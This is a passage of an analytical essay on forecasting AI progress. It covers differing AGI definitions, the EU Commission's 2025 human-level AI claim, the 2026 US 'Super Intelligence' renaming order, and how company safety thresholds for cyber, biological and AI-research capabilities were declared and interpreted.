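| Fixed dates or fixed probabilities | Survey and definition | 17 years |
| Respondents who studied in Asia or elsewhere | Survey and definition | 11 years |
| AI Impacts' researchers or AI Digest's forecasters | Roughly the definition | 17 years |

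The last row compares AI Impacts' date of 2047 with the AI Digest survey under way when OpenAI announced o3. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that AI Digest's forecasters gave a median of 2030 for HLMI, which they took to mean AI better than humans at every *cognitive* task. Leaving out physical work should make the date earlier, and they answered about a year after AI Impacts' respondents. The two groups were also very different. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* describes AI Digest's forecasters as mostly junior, and AI Digest had recruited them mainly through its newsletter and posts on X.

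LEAP's results make it hard to attribute most of that gap to the word "cognitive". The LEAP definition also excludes physical work, and it allows the AI to cost five times as much as a person, whereas AI Impacts required it to be cheaper. LEAP's experts still gave 2050, twenty years later than AI Digest's forecasters. LEAP also requires a commercial product and a majority vote, which could add a few years, but probably not twenty.

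Forecasters also disagree when they all get the same question. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), LEAP's white paper, finds that disagreement between experts accounts for about half of the total variation in their forecasts. The Forecasting Research Institute found wide disagreement even about scores on LiveCodeBench Pro, which forecasters can predict without having to interpret "general" or "human-level". In a pilot with the institute, METR (2025) asked 8 AI forecasting experts and 10 superforecasters what would follow from the same hypothetical advances. This is the right way to find out whether people disagree about the evidence or about what it implies, but 18 people are too few to settle the question.

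The RAND conclusion therefore holds up. A shared definition of AGI would remove some large gaps between forecasts, but they would probably still differ by a decade or two because forecasters disagree about how AI will develop.

### The rules or the headline?

A written definition only helps if forecasters read it, and the evidence on whether they do is indirect. Some clearly do, such as a trader on Manifold's *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?* who bet against it "because of 'Montezuma's revenge' and 'unified system' requirements". The later dates for the harder Metaculus list also suggest that many forecasters know the tests differ. During 2025, the forecast date for weakly general AI slipped even though models improved greatly. This also suggests that many forecasters read the criteria, because someone who read only the title would have had little reason to expect a delay.

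Other forecasts fit the questions' titles better than their rules. In October 2026, Metaculus forecasters expected the first superintelligent AI 28 months after weakly general AI. Counting from their September 2027 median for weakly general AI, that gives January 2030, ten months before their median for general AI. Yet a superintelligence should be able to hold a two-hour conversation and build a model car, as the general AI question requires. Medians from different questions don't add up exactly, and only 357 people had answered the one about superintelligence. Still, exploring 24 rooms of an Atari game, a requirement for weakly general AI, is an odd starting point for a countdown to superintelligence. Those forecasters may have been picturing something closer to what people usually mean by AGI.

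The factors that users list on Metaculus's general AI page support the same conclusion. They include funding for AI companies, a war over Taiwan and an article predicting an intelligence explosion in 2027. All of these could affect the date, but none of the leading factors mentions robots or Turing tests.

Professional readers can also misread the wording. In a RAND review, Sarma and colleagues write that full automation of labour in the AI Impacts survey "requires not just capability but also economic deployment". Grace and colleagues, who ran the survey, had told respondents to consider capability alone. Language models drafted most of the review, and the human researchers who checked it did not correct the mistake. Grace and colleagues suspect that some of their respondents misread the question in the same way.

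Metaculus could test how much its written criteria affect forecasts by showing one group of new forecasters only the question's title and another the full criteria. If both groups gave the same date, the criteria would have little effect on the forecast, even though Metaculus would still use them to judge who was right.

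## Governments on human-level AI: Brussels in 2025 and Washington in 2026

Metaculus attaches a page of rules to each of its questions about human-level AI, but politicians rarely attach any to their claims. On 20 May 2025 Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, told a conference on the EU budget that a few years earlier "we thought AI would only approach human reasoning around 2050". She continued, "Now we expect this to happen already next year."

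In *Speech by President von der Leyen at the Annual EU Budget Conference*, von der Leyen (2025) explained that 90% of the EU's multi-year budget is allocated from the start, and said she wanted the next one to be more flexible. She gave AI, floods and heatwaves as examples of why. Right after giving a date for AI, she said it was "simply impossible to determine today" where innovation would lead by the end of the next budget. Her argument for flexibility didn't need the date. If anything, it is stronger without one, because a government that knew what was coming could plan for it.

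### Three executives and a speech

The Irish Council for Civil Liberties, a campaign group, filed a freedom of information request asking where the claim came from. Combs writes in *Ursula von der Leyen urged to retract AI comments on superintelligence* that the Commission eventually supplied quotes from Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Sam Altman of OpenAI.

Amodei, Huang and Altman had all talked publicly about human-level AI before the speech, though the Commission may have used remarks other than their best-known ones. In his essay *Machines of Loving Grace* (October 2024), Amodei wrote that "powerful AI", smarter than a Nobel prizewinner in most fields, could come as early as 2026 but might take much longer. In March 2024 Huang guessed that AI would pass any test people set for it within five years (by 2029), but added that AGI by other definitions might be much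 further off. In January 2025 Altman claimed to know how to build AGI but gave no date for it.

Von der Leyen's speech treated the earliest date in Amodei's remarks as the expected date and left out his warning that it might take much longer, though Amodei himself sounded surer on other occasions. The speech also described the event more vaguely. "Approach human reasoning" is a far weaker description than "smarter than a Nobel prizewinner", so her prediction was much easier to fulfil.

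The comparison with 2050 may be misleading too. That date falls between the median forecasts for high-level machine intelligence in two surveys of AI researchers, which were 2060 in the 2022 survey and 2047 in the 2023 survey. If the 2050 date came from researchers, the speech compared their old forecast with the executives' new one, and some of the 24-year change came from asking different people. The researchers' own median still fell by 13 years between the two surveys, which is a large change.

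Other people then made the claim stronger. The Lifeboat Foundation's *President of European Commission expects human-level AI by 2026* quoted the passage accurately, but its title overstates the claim, because AI can approach human reasoning without reaching it. The headline on Combs's article uses the word "superintelligence", which does not appear in the speech.

### The letter and the reply

On 10 November 2025 the ICCL published an open letter in which 73 scientists asked von der Leyen to withdraw the statement (MLex, *European Commission asked by 73 scientists to withdraw 'AI hype' statement*, 2025). The letter, which the Czech blog post *AI a velká očekávání (4)* (2025) reproduces, called her claim "unscientific and inaccurate" and described the executives' remarks as marketing driven by profit and ideology "rather than empirical evidence and formal proof". A week later the letter had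 more than 200 signatories.

A Commission spokesperson replied that the Commission was "not predicting human-level AI next year", according to RTÉ's *Scientists call on EU Commission President to withdraw AI comment*. The Commission was only saying that progress was faster than older forecasts had suggested and that planning should stay flexible. The surveys support that weaker claim. But von der Leyen had said "we expect this to happen already next year", and the reply neither withdrew those words nor explained what "this" was. The vague wording let the Commission deny the stronger interpretation without admitting a mistake.

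The scientists were right about the sourcing. All three executives run companies that gain when governments expect rapid progress, and Huang sells chips to the other two, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among three independent observers. The executives also knew things that outsiders did not, which is a reason to consider their views but not to rely on them alone. The Commission could have cited the Metaculus median date for general AI, then around 2030, alongside the researchers' 2047. A 17-year gap between two reasonable sources would have been a better argument for a flexible budget than a single date.

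The letter had a weaker case for calling the claim "inaccurate". That was also a forecast, because 2026 was still seven weeks away, and the letter didn't define "human reasoning" any better than the speech had. Nobody can formally prove a forecast, either. CADE's *Scientists urge European Commission to retract “unscientific” AI claims* reports the signatories' view that no empirical data supported predictions of imminent human-level reasoning. But AI models had already met the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which was relevant data even though it didn't show that human-level reasoning was a year away.

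It is harder to show that the claim affected policy. *AI Hype Is Steering EU Policy Off Course* (Shrishak and Birhane, 2025), which criticizes the speech, cites the AI Continent plan, in which the Commission expects the next models to bring a leap "towards Artificial General Intelligence". It also cites the Commission's in-house chatbot project, which will cost about €7 million over three years. The plan's wording resembles the executives', and the word "towards" makes its prediction almost impossible to falsify. But the Commission could sensibly buy its staff a chatbot whatever it believed about human-level reasoning, and the article identifies no spending that depended on the 2026 date.

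### Did AI approach human reasoning in 2026?

Von der Leyen's claim was badly supported, but it could still turn out to be right. In November 2026 AI proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers that mathematicians had failed to prove since 1859. Whether this makes her claim right depends on what she meant.

| Reading of the claim | Can anyone score it? | Result by early December 2026 |
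|---|---|---|
| AI gets closer to human reasoning than it was | Not usefully, since any progress counts | True, as in most years |
| AI solves a problem that the best human mathematicians could not | Yes | True |
| AI matches people on a particular reasoning test | Yes, if somebody names the test in advance | Depends on the test. For the Olympiad, it happened in 2025 |
| AI reasons well enough to do an office job | Yes, if an employer sets the standard | False by Epoch AI's standard in November |
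| AI matches people at every kind of reasoning | Only with a jury like LEAP's | Almost certainly false, given the office result |
| AI reasons in the same way as people | No, because there is no agreed account of how people reason | Unknown |

"Approach" now looks like an understatement for mathematics. The proof is much weaker evidence about the reasoning an office manager needs, which involves incomplete information and decisions whose results may not be clear for months. Mathematicians can check a proof line by line, and a system can use similar checks to discard its failed attempts, but few other kinds of work allow this.

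Suppose "we expect" meant an 80% probability. The claim's Brier score, where lower is better, would be 0.04 if the event was solving a famous problem and 0.64 if it was meeting Epoch's employee standard. Someone who shared the scientists' scepticism and gave the claim a 10% chance would score 0.81 on the first reading and 0.01 on the second. Because neither side specified the event, neither can fairly claim to have won.

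In May 2025, the speech gave forecasters almost no separate evidence. Anyone who had already accounted for what Amodei, Huang and Altman were saying should not have raised the forecast again because the Commission's president agreed with them. But until the ICCL obtained the Commission's sources, outsiders could reasonably have assumed that the Commission had asked its own scientists.

### An exact figure with a worse source

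Four months after that speech, another member of the Commission made a much more precise claim with even less support. Ekaterina Zaharieva, the research commissioner, said on 25 September 2025 that in materials science AI "could drive patent filings up by almost 40%". Science|Business, a research policy news service, traced the figure to its likely source, a paper by a doctoral student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). The paper reported that patent filings rose by 39% when scientists at a company used AI to look for new materials.

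MIT had disowned the paper in May, saying it had no confidence in the data. A Commission spokesperson did not deny that the paper was the source, but pointed to an article in *Nature* that does not mention AI's effect on patents.

The exact figure made the claim easier to check. Reporters could match "almost 40%" to 39% and ask materials scientists whether any other study had measured AI's effect on patents. None of the scientists knew of one. "Approach human reasoning" could have come from dozens of speeches and blog posts, so the ICCL had to ask the Commission. Forecasters can usually find out more quickly whether to trust a claim if it contains a number, but the number itself is no reason to trust it more.

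### Washington renames AI

The American government has since adopted a much stronger term than von der Leyen's and applied it to every AI system. On 29 September 2026 President Donald Trump signed an executive order, the White House's *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026), which directs federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" or "SI" instead of "artificial intelligence" or "AI". The instruction covers letters, websites, reports and policy documents, but not laws or documents that agencies have already issued, according to the law firm Wiley's *Executive Order Rebrands AI as “Super Intelligence”* (2026).

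According to the order's introduction, today's leading systems increasingly represent "not merely artificial intelligence, but a new era of Super Intelligence". Trump repeated the point on 4 December, calling the new name "a much more accurate term" (Giella, 2026, *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*).

The order defines Super Intelligence using the existing legal definition of artificial intelligence, which the U.S. Code's *Definitions* gives as a machine-based system that makes "predictions, recommendations or decisions" for objectives that people have set. Spam filters and programs that recommend films therefore count as Super Intelligence under the order.

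*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, proposed by members of Congress Sanders and Casar, would prohibit "Artificial Superintelligence" and send people who build it to prison for up to 20 years. The bill's definition includes AI that only matches human abilities, which most people in the field would call AGI.

| Who uses the term | What it covers | Does it exist? |
|---|---|---|
| The executive order | Any machine that predicts, recommends or decides | Yes, and it has for decades |
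| Sanders and Casar's bill | AI that matches or exceeds people across "a broad range of domains or tasks", or could be easily modified to do so. It also covers AI able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity | Disputed, because "broad range" has no agreed meaning |
| Most AI researchers | AI that surpasses the best human minds in virtually every field | Not yet |

A headline such as "Senator calls for ban on superintelligence" could therefore refer to very different policies, including a ban that, under the order's definition, would apply to email software.

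### Counting mentions

Researchers sometimes measure how seriously a government takes a subject by counting how often officials use a term. The order makes those counts misleading. On 2 October the White House's AI.gov site used "AI" 45 times and never used "Super Intelligence", according to Inside the Suits' *The government stops saying AI* (2026), a page from a small independent site that tracks public promises. By 29 October the White House site was called SI.gov and did not contain "AI". A researcher relying on word counts would wrongly conclude that the White House had lost interest in AI and turned to superintelligence in less than four weeks.

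A hypothetical example shows how large the error could be. Suppose agencies publish 100 documents about AI each month, and two of them discuss superintelligence in the researchers' sense. If agencies then follow the order in 80% of the other 98, the term would appear in about 80 documents a month. Mentions would rise fortyfold, even though officials would be paying no more attention to AI that surpasses people.

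Spelling helps a little in distinguishing the government's new term from the technology industry's. The order uses two capitalised words, while the industry usually writes "superintelligence" as one, but journalists and lawyers mix the two forms. *AI by any other name?*, Dickey's article for privacy professionals, uses two words for the government's term in its text and one in its summary. The abbreviation "SI" is more confusing. The National Institute of Standards and Technology, which writes voluntary standards for AI, is also America's measurement agency and has long used "SI" for the International System of Units, so a search of its publications for "SI" will return many results about units of measurement.

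Agencies have also not completely switched terms. Giella found that the State Department describes one project as its "flagship effort on Super Intelligence" but uses "AI" four times further down the page. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, has ordered state agencies to keep using "artificial intelligence". Federal and Californian documents would now differ in vocabulary even where the policies were identical.

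The White House has also applied the new name to older policies. Its *America's Super Intelligence Initiatives* lists a July 2025 order as "The American SI Stack". This appears to be the order that Ballotpedia's *Promoting the Export of the American AI Technology Stack* (2025) records under its original title. Inside the Suits notes that the official fact sheet refers to the previous administration's "SI policies". Someone who counts mentions by the date of each policy could conclude that Washington was regulating superintelligence years before it adopted the new name. Archived copies of the pages prevent this mistake, and counting "AI" and "SI" as one term prevents most others.

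### Writing a question about the term

Before the order, a forecaster could have asked, "Will the US government set up a body on superintelligence by the end of 2027?" A yes would have suggested that officials were taking extremely capable AI seriously. The administration now has a Super Intelligence Task Force, which has issued guidance on how companies should comply with AI rules. Anyone resolving the question by the task force's name would have to answer yes, although the guidance could apply to ordinary software.

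The order also removes information that the word used to carry. If an agency had described a system as superintelligent in August 2026, that would have been surprising and worth investigating. An agency that writes "SI" because the president requires it would do so however capable its software was, so the wording should not change a forecast.

People outside the executive branch can still decide whether to use the word, and some have applied it to ordinary products. Inside the Suits records that Michael Dell, who runs the computer maker Dell, used the heading "Trusted Infrastructure for Super Intelligence" for a product post the day after Trump signed the order. Ted Lieu, a Democratic congressman, has promised that Congress will reserve the term for leading models at or near "the high bar of super intelligence". If members do, forecasters will still be able to learn something from Congress's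 use of the word, although Lieu did not say where the bar is.

A question writer can avoid most of these problems by describing the ability instead of using the label. "Will a federal agency report that an AI system outperforms the best human experts in at least ten named fields?" is clumsy, but a change of label can't change the answer. A writer who has to use the term should specify which definition applies and exclude documents that use it only because of the order.

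Even a forecasting question that relies on the official definition needs to specify the date of that definition. The order gave Trump's science adviser until 28 November 2026 to propose a new legal definition of Super Intelligence. If Congress eventually limits the term to very capable systems, a spam filter that counted as Super Intelligence in 2026 could stop counting even if its code stayed the same.

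## Danger levels in company safety frameworks

Washington's term "Super Intelligence" covers almost any software, but the companies that build the strongest models use narrower terms in their safety frameworks. These frameworks set danger thresholds for abilities that could help cause a catastrophe. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two levels, "High" and "Critical". OpenAI does not release a model that reaches "High" until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk of severe harm. If a model reaches "Critical", OpenAI also requires those safeguards during development, whether or not it plans a release.

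A company's declaration that a model has reached a danger threshold is better evidence than most announcements, because it commits the company to extra work and sometimes to a delay. Such declarations are also useful for forecasting questions, since anyone can look up whether OpenAI, for example, has made one. But the same company sets the threshold, tests the model and announces the result.

### What the thresholds require

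The table gives the main wording from OpenAI's framework of April 2025, Anthropic's policy of July 2026 and Google DeepMind's framework of September 2025. Italics mark words that two careful evaluators could interpret differently. A zero-day exploit is an attack through a software flaw that the software's maker doesn't know about.

| Danger | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
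| Known biological or chemical weapons | High: "*meaningful* counterfactual assistance" to novices | Can "*significantly* help" people with basic technical backgrounds | Gives people with low to medium resources uplift that adds expected harm "at *severe scale*" |
| New biological or chemical weapons | Critical: enables an expert to develop a "*highly dangerous* novel threat vector", among other routes | Can "*functionally substitute* for the scarce human expertise" needed | No separate level |
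| Cyberattacks | Critical: zero-day exploits "in *many hardened* real-world critical systems", among other routes | Not among its core threats | "*Sufficient* uplift with *high impact* cyber attacks" |
| AI that improves AI | High: like giving every researcher a "*highly performant* mid-career research engineer assistant". Critical: a "*superhuman* research-scientist agent", or progress five times as fast as in 2024 for several months | Could replace all its research scientists and engineers, or "double the rate of progress", *plausibly* because of automation | "AI progress *substantially* accelerating from historical rates", or full automation of any team at Google that improves AI |

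The danger levels in the top row depend on the words "meaningful" and "significantly", but neither company sets a minimum effect that would qualify. Suppose an AI system raises the share of novices who finish a difficult laboratory task from 5% to 7%. That is two more novices in every hundred, or a 40% relative increase, and an evaluator could defend saying either that the system has reached the danger level or that it hasn't.

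Whether a model crosses a threshold also depends on the baseline. OpenAI compares a novice using its model with one who has the tools of 2021, and Anthropic's threshold for new weapons uses a world with only the best AI models of 2023. A new model can therefore exceed a threshold even if it offers nothing beyond last year's model.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) clarifies some of its terms in footnotes. The catastrophe must be comparable to COVID-19 or worse, and the "small number" of specialists whom the AI would replace means hundreds. "Functionally substitute" has no footnote, though whether a model has passed the threshold depends mostly on what that phrase means. Anthropic also admits in the policy that it can't yet specify in much detail which tests will show that a model has passed a threshold.

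Anthropic's policy is most exact about the pace of AI progress. Doubling the rate means making two years' normal progress in one. In its example, a measure of models' effective scale normally grows 9-fold each year, so at double the rate it would grow 81-fold (9 × 9). Someone who took "double" to mean 18-fold would declare the threshold met when progress was only about 1.3 times as fast as normal. Exact thresholds can also be compared across companies. A company whose progress had doubled because of AI would meet Anthropic's threshold but be far below OpenAI's Critical level, which requires a fivefold speed-up.

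Thresholds can also change while a forecast is still open. Anthropic issued five versions of its policy between 24 February and 8 July 2026 and revised the threshold for new weapons in the fourth (Anthropic, 2026). In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz thinks the newer wording is narrower, because it covers only AI that replaces scarce experts, not AI that helps in other ways.

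Mowshowitz expects companies to follow the spirit of their thresholds more than the letter. He thinks a company would rewrite or work around a threshold if a model technically crossed it but seemed harmless, and would treat an obviously dangerous model as having crossed even if it technically hadn't. On that view, someone forecasting whether a company will declare a threshold crossed should focus less on the threshold's wording than on how worried the company's staff are.

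### OpenAI's Astra and three verbs

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in Astra, a model it had not yet released. It had reached this conclusion the night before, based on preliminary evaluations and expert assessments (*Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, 2026). By 18 August, OpenAI was saying that Astra "may" have these capabilities (*Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, 2026). On 1 September, it said it now believed that Astra met the Critical threshold (*Path to Astra*, 2026).

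The three phrases mean different things. "Meets" describes the model. "Cannot rule out" mostly describes the evidence, and a company that had run no tests could truthfully say it about any model. "May" suggests some positive evidence, but it is as vague about the probability as Sherman Kent's "serious possibility" was. OpenAI did not distinguish between the last two. Its August 18 post said that the August 7 decision had "determined that Astra may have critical cyber capabilities".

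A company can be right to act on a low probability of danger. Suppose treating a dangerous model as safe would do 20 times as much damage as delaying a safe one. Precautions would then be worthwhile whenever the probability of danger exceeds 1/21, or about 5%. A company following this rule would make the same precautionary declaration at 6% and at 90%, so the declaration doesn't measure the model's capabilities.

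The difference can be large in a forecast. Take a forecaster who gives a model a 20% chance of having some dangerous ability, and assume that the company would say "cannot rule out" with probability 0.95 if the model had it and 0.5 if it didn't. Hearing the phrase should raise the forecast to 32%. If the company would say "meets" with probability 0.7 for a model that had the ability and 0.05 for one that didn't, hearing that should raise it to 78%. (All of these numbers are invented.)

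OpenAI gave much more evidence for its September verdict. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried about contamination, so it built a new test from 20 serious, more recently disclosed flaws. Astra did far better on it than OpenAI's previous model and found two unknown flaws during the test. In expert-led assessments, it also found and exploited new flaws in a well-protected browser and a well-protected operating system.

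This is strong evidence of a dangerous ability, but OpenAI still had to judge whether it met the threshold. The threshold requires exploits "of all severity levels" in "many" critical systems, and the expert assessments that OpenAI described covered one browser and one operating system. It also requires the model to work "without human intervention", but in its plain-language explanation of the verdict, OpenAI wrote "without a person guiding each step", which would allow occasional human help. A model can also meet the threshold by planning and carrying out a new kind of attack from only a general goal, and OpenAI did not specify which of the two routes applied to Astra.

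OpenAI made the decision itself. Under its framework, the Safety Advisory Group, a group of OpenAI leaders, recommends what safeguards a model needs. In August, OpenAI promised that government agencies and some safety organisations would also test Astra, but in its September post it based the decision on its own investigation.

The August statement, the first and weakest, had the largest practical effect. OpenAI paused work on Astra that did not meet stricter security rules and began to monitor every use of the model with tools. It estimated that monitoring added roughly 20% to the computing cost of the monitored work. Companies rarely accept such costs for publicity alone, so forecasters had some reason to take the statement seriously. OpenAI later reached the same conclusion, though one case is weak evidence of how often such warnings turn out to be right.

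Journalists can also mistake a capability rating for a risk rating. Kahn described Astra as the first model OpenAI had rated as posing "critical" cybersecurity risk. OpenAI had rated the model's capability, and believed its safeguards had reduced the risk enough for release. A forecaster who read only the news report might have overestimated the chance of a disaster, but accepting OpenAI's conclusion alone would have required trusting the safeguards.

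### Mythos 5.2 and the higher biology threshold

Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.2 on 9 November 2026 and judged that it had not reached CB-2, the company's threshold for new biological or chemical weapons. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that the public gets the same underlying model as Fable 5.2, with stronger safeguards. The CB-2 judgment is about the model's capabilities, so it applies to both Mythos and Fable, but ordinary Fable users should get much less help with anything dangerous.

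Anthropic had given the same verdict on two earlier versions, with varying confidence. For Mythos 5, Anthropic called the verdict "a much less clear judgment" than for previous models, and thought that the model without its safeguards could "significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". For Mythos 5.1, Anthropic held the judgment "with some uncertainty". A forecaster who records each verdict as a plain "no" loses these qualifications, which are the most useful part. Anthropic's view of Mythos 5 also shows how much the current threshold leaves out, since a model could greatly help a well-funded team without replacing its rarest experts.

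Much of the evidence on Mythos 5.2 came from an exercise in which teams used the model on hard research problems and graders scored their reports. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the main results from Anthropic's system card, the document that describes a model's tests.

| Measure | Result | What it suggests about CB-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Time to reproduce the work without the model, as graders estimated | 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Claude Opus 5.5 | Closer |
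| Participants who thought the task impossible in 16 hours without the model | 27 of 32 | Closer |
| Best feasibility score for any report so far | 3 out of 10 | Still far away |
| Quality of the model's judgment | "Subtle yet pervasive failures", such as overrating how new an idea was | Still far away |

The first two results show that the model saves a lot of time. The other two bear more directly on whether it can replace a leading specialist, who is valuable mainly for knowing which ideas will work. Anthropic's verdict therefore seems reasonable. But the two scenarios dealt with viruses that infect bacteria and with rare-earth metals, so the verdict also depends on a judgment about what the results imply about weapons.

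Mowshowitz agrees that Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the threshold but doubts the method. He describes such assessments as gathering a lot of data and then going by "vibes". He asks what higher number would have changed the verdict. Each model scores a little better than the last, and he is not convinced this approach would catch a sudden jump in advance.

The objection is serious for forecasters, because nobody can predict when a score will cross a line the company has not drawn. But drawing the line in advance has its own problems. If OpenAI had chosen a perfect score on ExploitBench as its test for Critical, Astra would have passed partly by exploiting flaws it might have seen in training. Anthropic could still publish a range, such as by saying that a feasibility score above 6 from several teams would normally count as crossing the line, and then explain any exception.

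### A threshold met by expectation

On 10 November 2026, one day after launching Mythos 5.2, Anthropic disclosed that it had met a different threshold, for AI that speeds up AI research. It based this on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress, "rather than on what we have observed from current models" (filing for the company's planned share sale, quoted in Zinner 2026, *Derived from Lagging Indicators*). The Mythos 5.2 system card, dated the day of the launch, had stated that the model did not meet the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain".

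Both documents follow the policy, which counts a doubling of progress that Anthropic will "observe or expect". The filing gives a good reason for including expectations. Measurements of progress come late, so a company that waited for them might act only after the speed-up had happened. But including expectations makes the declaration a forecast, and outsiders can't check it because the filing doesn't specify which models Anthropic has in mind, how much they will speed up research, or when. A forecaster who treats the declaration as an observation and then adds a guess about future models counts the same expected progress twice.

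It is also unclear how close Anthropic had come by the summer. Its August risk report put the speed-up at less than a factor of 2. METR, which had access to the full version, calculated a factor of 1.97 from the report's figures. METR thought it plausible that Anthropic had crossed the threshold by 15 July, although most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking it had not. With the policy's example numbers, a factor of 1.97 means a 76-fold improvement in a year, compared with 81-fold for a factor of 2, and probably nobody can measure progress that finely. Mowshowitz thinks that Anthropic should have declared the threshold met for Mythos 5.2 too.

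The resolution of a forecasting question on this subject could have depended on its wording. "Will Anthropic declare its AI research threshold met in 2026?" resolves to yes because of the filing. A question asking whether Anthropic would declare that a released model meets the threshold would not have resolved to yes by the time of the filing, because Anthropic had not yet done so. Zinner found no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom, so a resolver who checked only there would have got the first question wrong.

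### Is an "intern" past a danger threshold?

OpenAI's self-improvement thresholds and its "research intern" announcement use different criteria. A system qualifies as an intern if it can do well-defined research tasks under direction, but it reaches the High threshold only if its effect on the company, compared with 2024, is as large as that of giving every researcher a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant.

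Going by job titles, the intern is well short of High, because an intern needs the steps spelled out, while a mid-career engineer can work them out from a loosely described goal. But several interns might have as much effect as one engineer. OpenAI has not published how much of a mid-career engineer's day an agent-workday is worth. If it were about a third, the 3.1 agent-workdays that OpenAI counted per human workday would already give the average researcher the equivalent of one mid-career engineer as an assistant.

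The word "every" makes the High threshold harder to reach. OpenAI's heaviest users of agents spend far more on them than the median researcher does, so the average speedup could reach the High level while most people's work had sped up much less. The intern announcement is therefore modest evidence that OpenAI was approaching High. It is very weak evidence about Critical, because a superhuman research scientist would not need well-defined tasks.

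As with Google DeepMind's two statements, the incentives differ. A forecaster should expect a company to apply a looser standard when judging whether it has met a goal it promised in public than when judging whether it has reached a threshold that brings new obligations.

### A declaration beside a measured effect

In May 2025, Anthropic gave Claude Opus 4 its stronger biological safeguards as a precaution. It had not determined that the model could significantly help a novice, but it could no longer clearly rule that out. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026) reports a trial from that summer of how much AI models of the same generation helped novices in practice. The researchers randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to work with either AI and the internet or the internet alone.

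AI help made no significant difference to how many people completed a core set of laboratory tasks. In the group with AI, four people (5.2%) completed the set, compared with five (6.6%) in the other group. Across the individual tasks, the researchers estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success by about 1.4, but the true figure could plausibly be between 0.74 and 2.62.

In statistics, "no significant difference" doesn't mean that there was no effect. So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a large effect. By a standard formula, researchers would need about 320 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling from 6.6%. The results make it unlikely that the tested models have a dramatic effect on novices, but they don't rule out the "significant" help that Anthropic's threshold describes.

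The trial's result does not show that Anthropic's precaution was a mistake, because Anthropic had claimed only that it was unsure. But a forecaster who read the precaution as a finding, and assumed in May 2025 that AI had made novices several times as capable in the laboratory, would have been wrong, as far as anyone can tell. The result is also weak evidence about Mythos 5.2, since the models in the trial were more than a year older.

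### Forecasts of AI-enabled biological risk

A 2025 study by the Forecasting Research Institute asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters about the risk of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people. The median expert put the risk at 0.3% a year, and said it would be 1.5% a year if an AI system matched a top team of virologists on a laboratory problem-solving test. Over ten years, those rates amount to about 3% and 14%.

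Most of the experts expected AI to reach that level only after 2030. The institute then had the test run on existing models and found that OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025, had already matched the team. Vague wording can't explain this error of at least five years, because the condition was a score on a named test, which is far more exact than "meaningful assistance".

Whether the risk had therefore risen to 1.5% is less clear. The experts were imagining the 2030s, when much besides the test score might have changed. They may also have assumed that an AI that answers questions as well as virologists could help an attacker about as much as a virologist would. The novice trial, held a few months after o3's release, gives some reason to doubt this assumption, at least for people without training. So although the test gives an exact score, its connection to harm is uncertain. The companies'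 thresholds avoid that problem by describing the harm directly, but they do so in words that nobody can score a model against.

In the same study, the median expert's forecast fell from 1.5% to 0.4% if governments required suppliers to screen orders for synthetic genetic material and AI companies protected their models better against misuse. When a company declares that a model has reached a danger threshold, forecasters should therefore raise their forecast of harm because the model is probably more capable, but also lower it because the company has promised to protect the model better. If the safeguards work as well as those experts hoped, they could cancel most of the increase.

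## How accurate forecasters of AI have been

Some biosecurity experts thought AI would not match a team of virologists until after 2030, but it did so at least five years earlier than they expected. If they had simply believed company hype, they should have predicted too early a date. Several other forecasts about AI can now be checked, and on questions about what AI systems can do, most of the errors also came from underestimating progress.

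### The 2022 tournament

Between June and October 2022, 169 superforecasters and subject experts took part in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. They made forecasts about AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics, and tried to change each other's minds. By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had known answers. The table shows the probabilities each group gave to four AI results that occurred, as reported in the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*.

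| Result | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on MATH, a test of competition mathematics | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Best score on MMLU, exam questions in many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| Best score on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

If each figure is the probability given to progress at least as fast as what occurred, a well-calibrated forecaster's figures should average about 50% over many questions, because AI should exceed the median forecast about as often as it falls short. Both groups averaged far below 50%, especially the superforecasters.

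Four questions are very few, though, and their results weren't independent. If they had been, the superforecasters' figures would imply a chance of about 1 in 32,000 that all four would happen. But better language models raised all four together. At the other extreme, if the results were as closely linked as possible, the chance of getting all four would equal the chance of the least likely one. That chance was about 1 in 43 for the superforecasters and 1 in 12 for the experts, so the outcome was not very surprising on the experts' figures.

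Although the experts were more accurate on AI, superforecasters and experts answering in their own fields were about equally accurate across the tournament's resolved questions. Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that both groups overestimated progress in climate technology. In 2024, machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes, while the median superforecaster had expected 0.32 million and the median expert 0.60 million. Both groups also expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to be much cheaper than it was, and the experts were again further off. The superforecasters therefore expected less change than the experts in both fields, which made them less accurate on AI but more accurate on climate.

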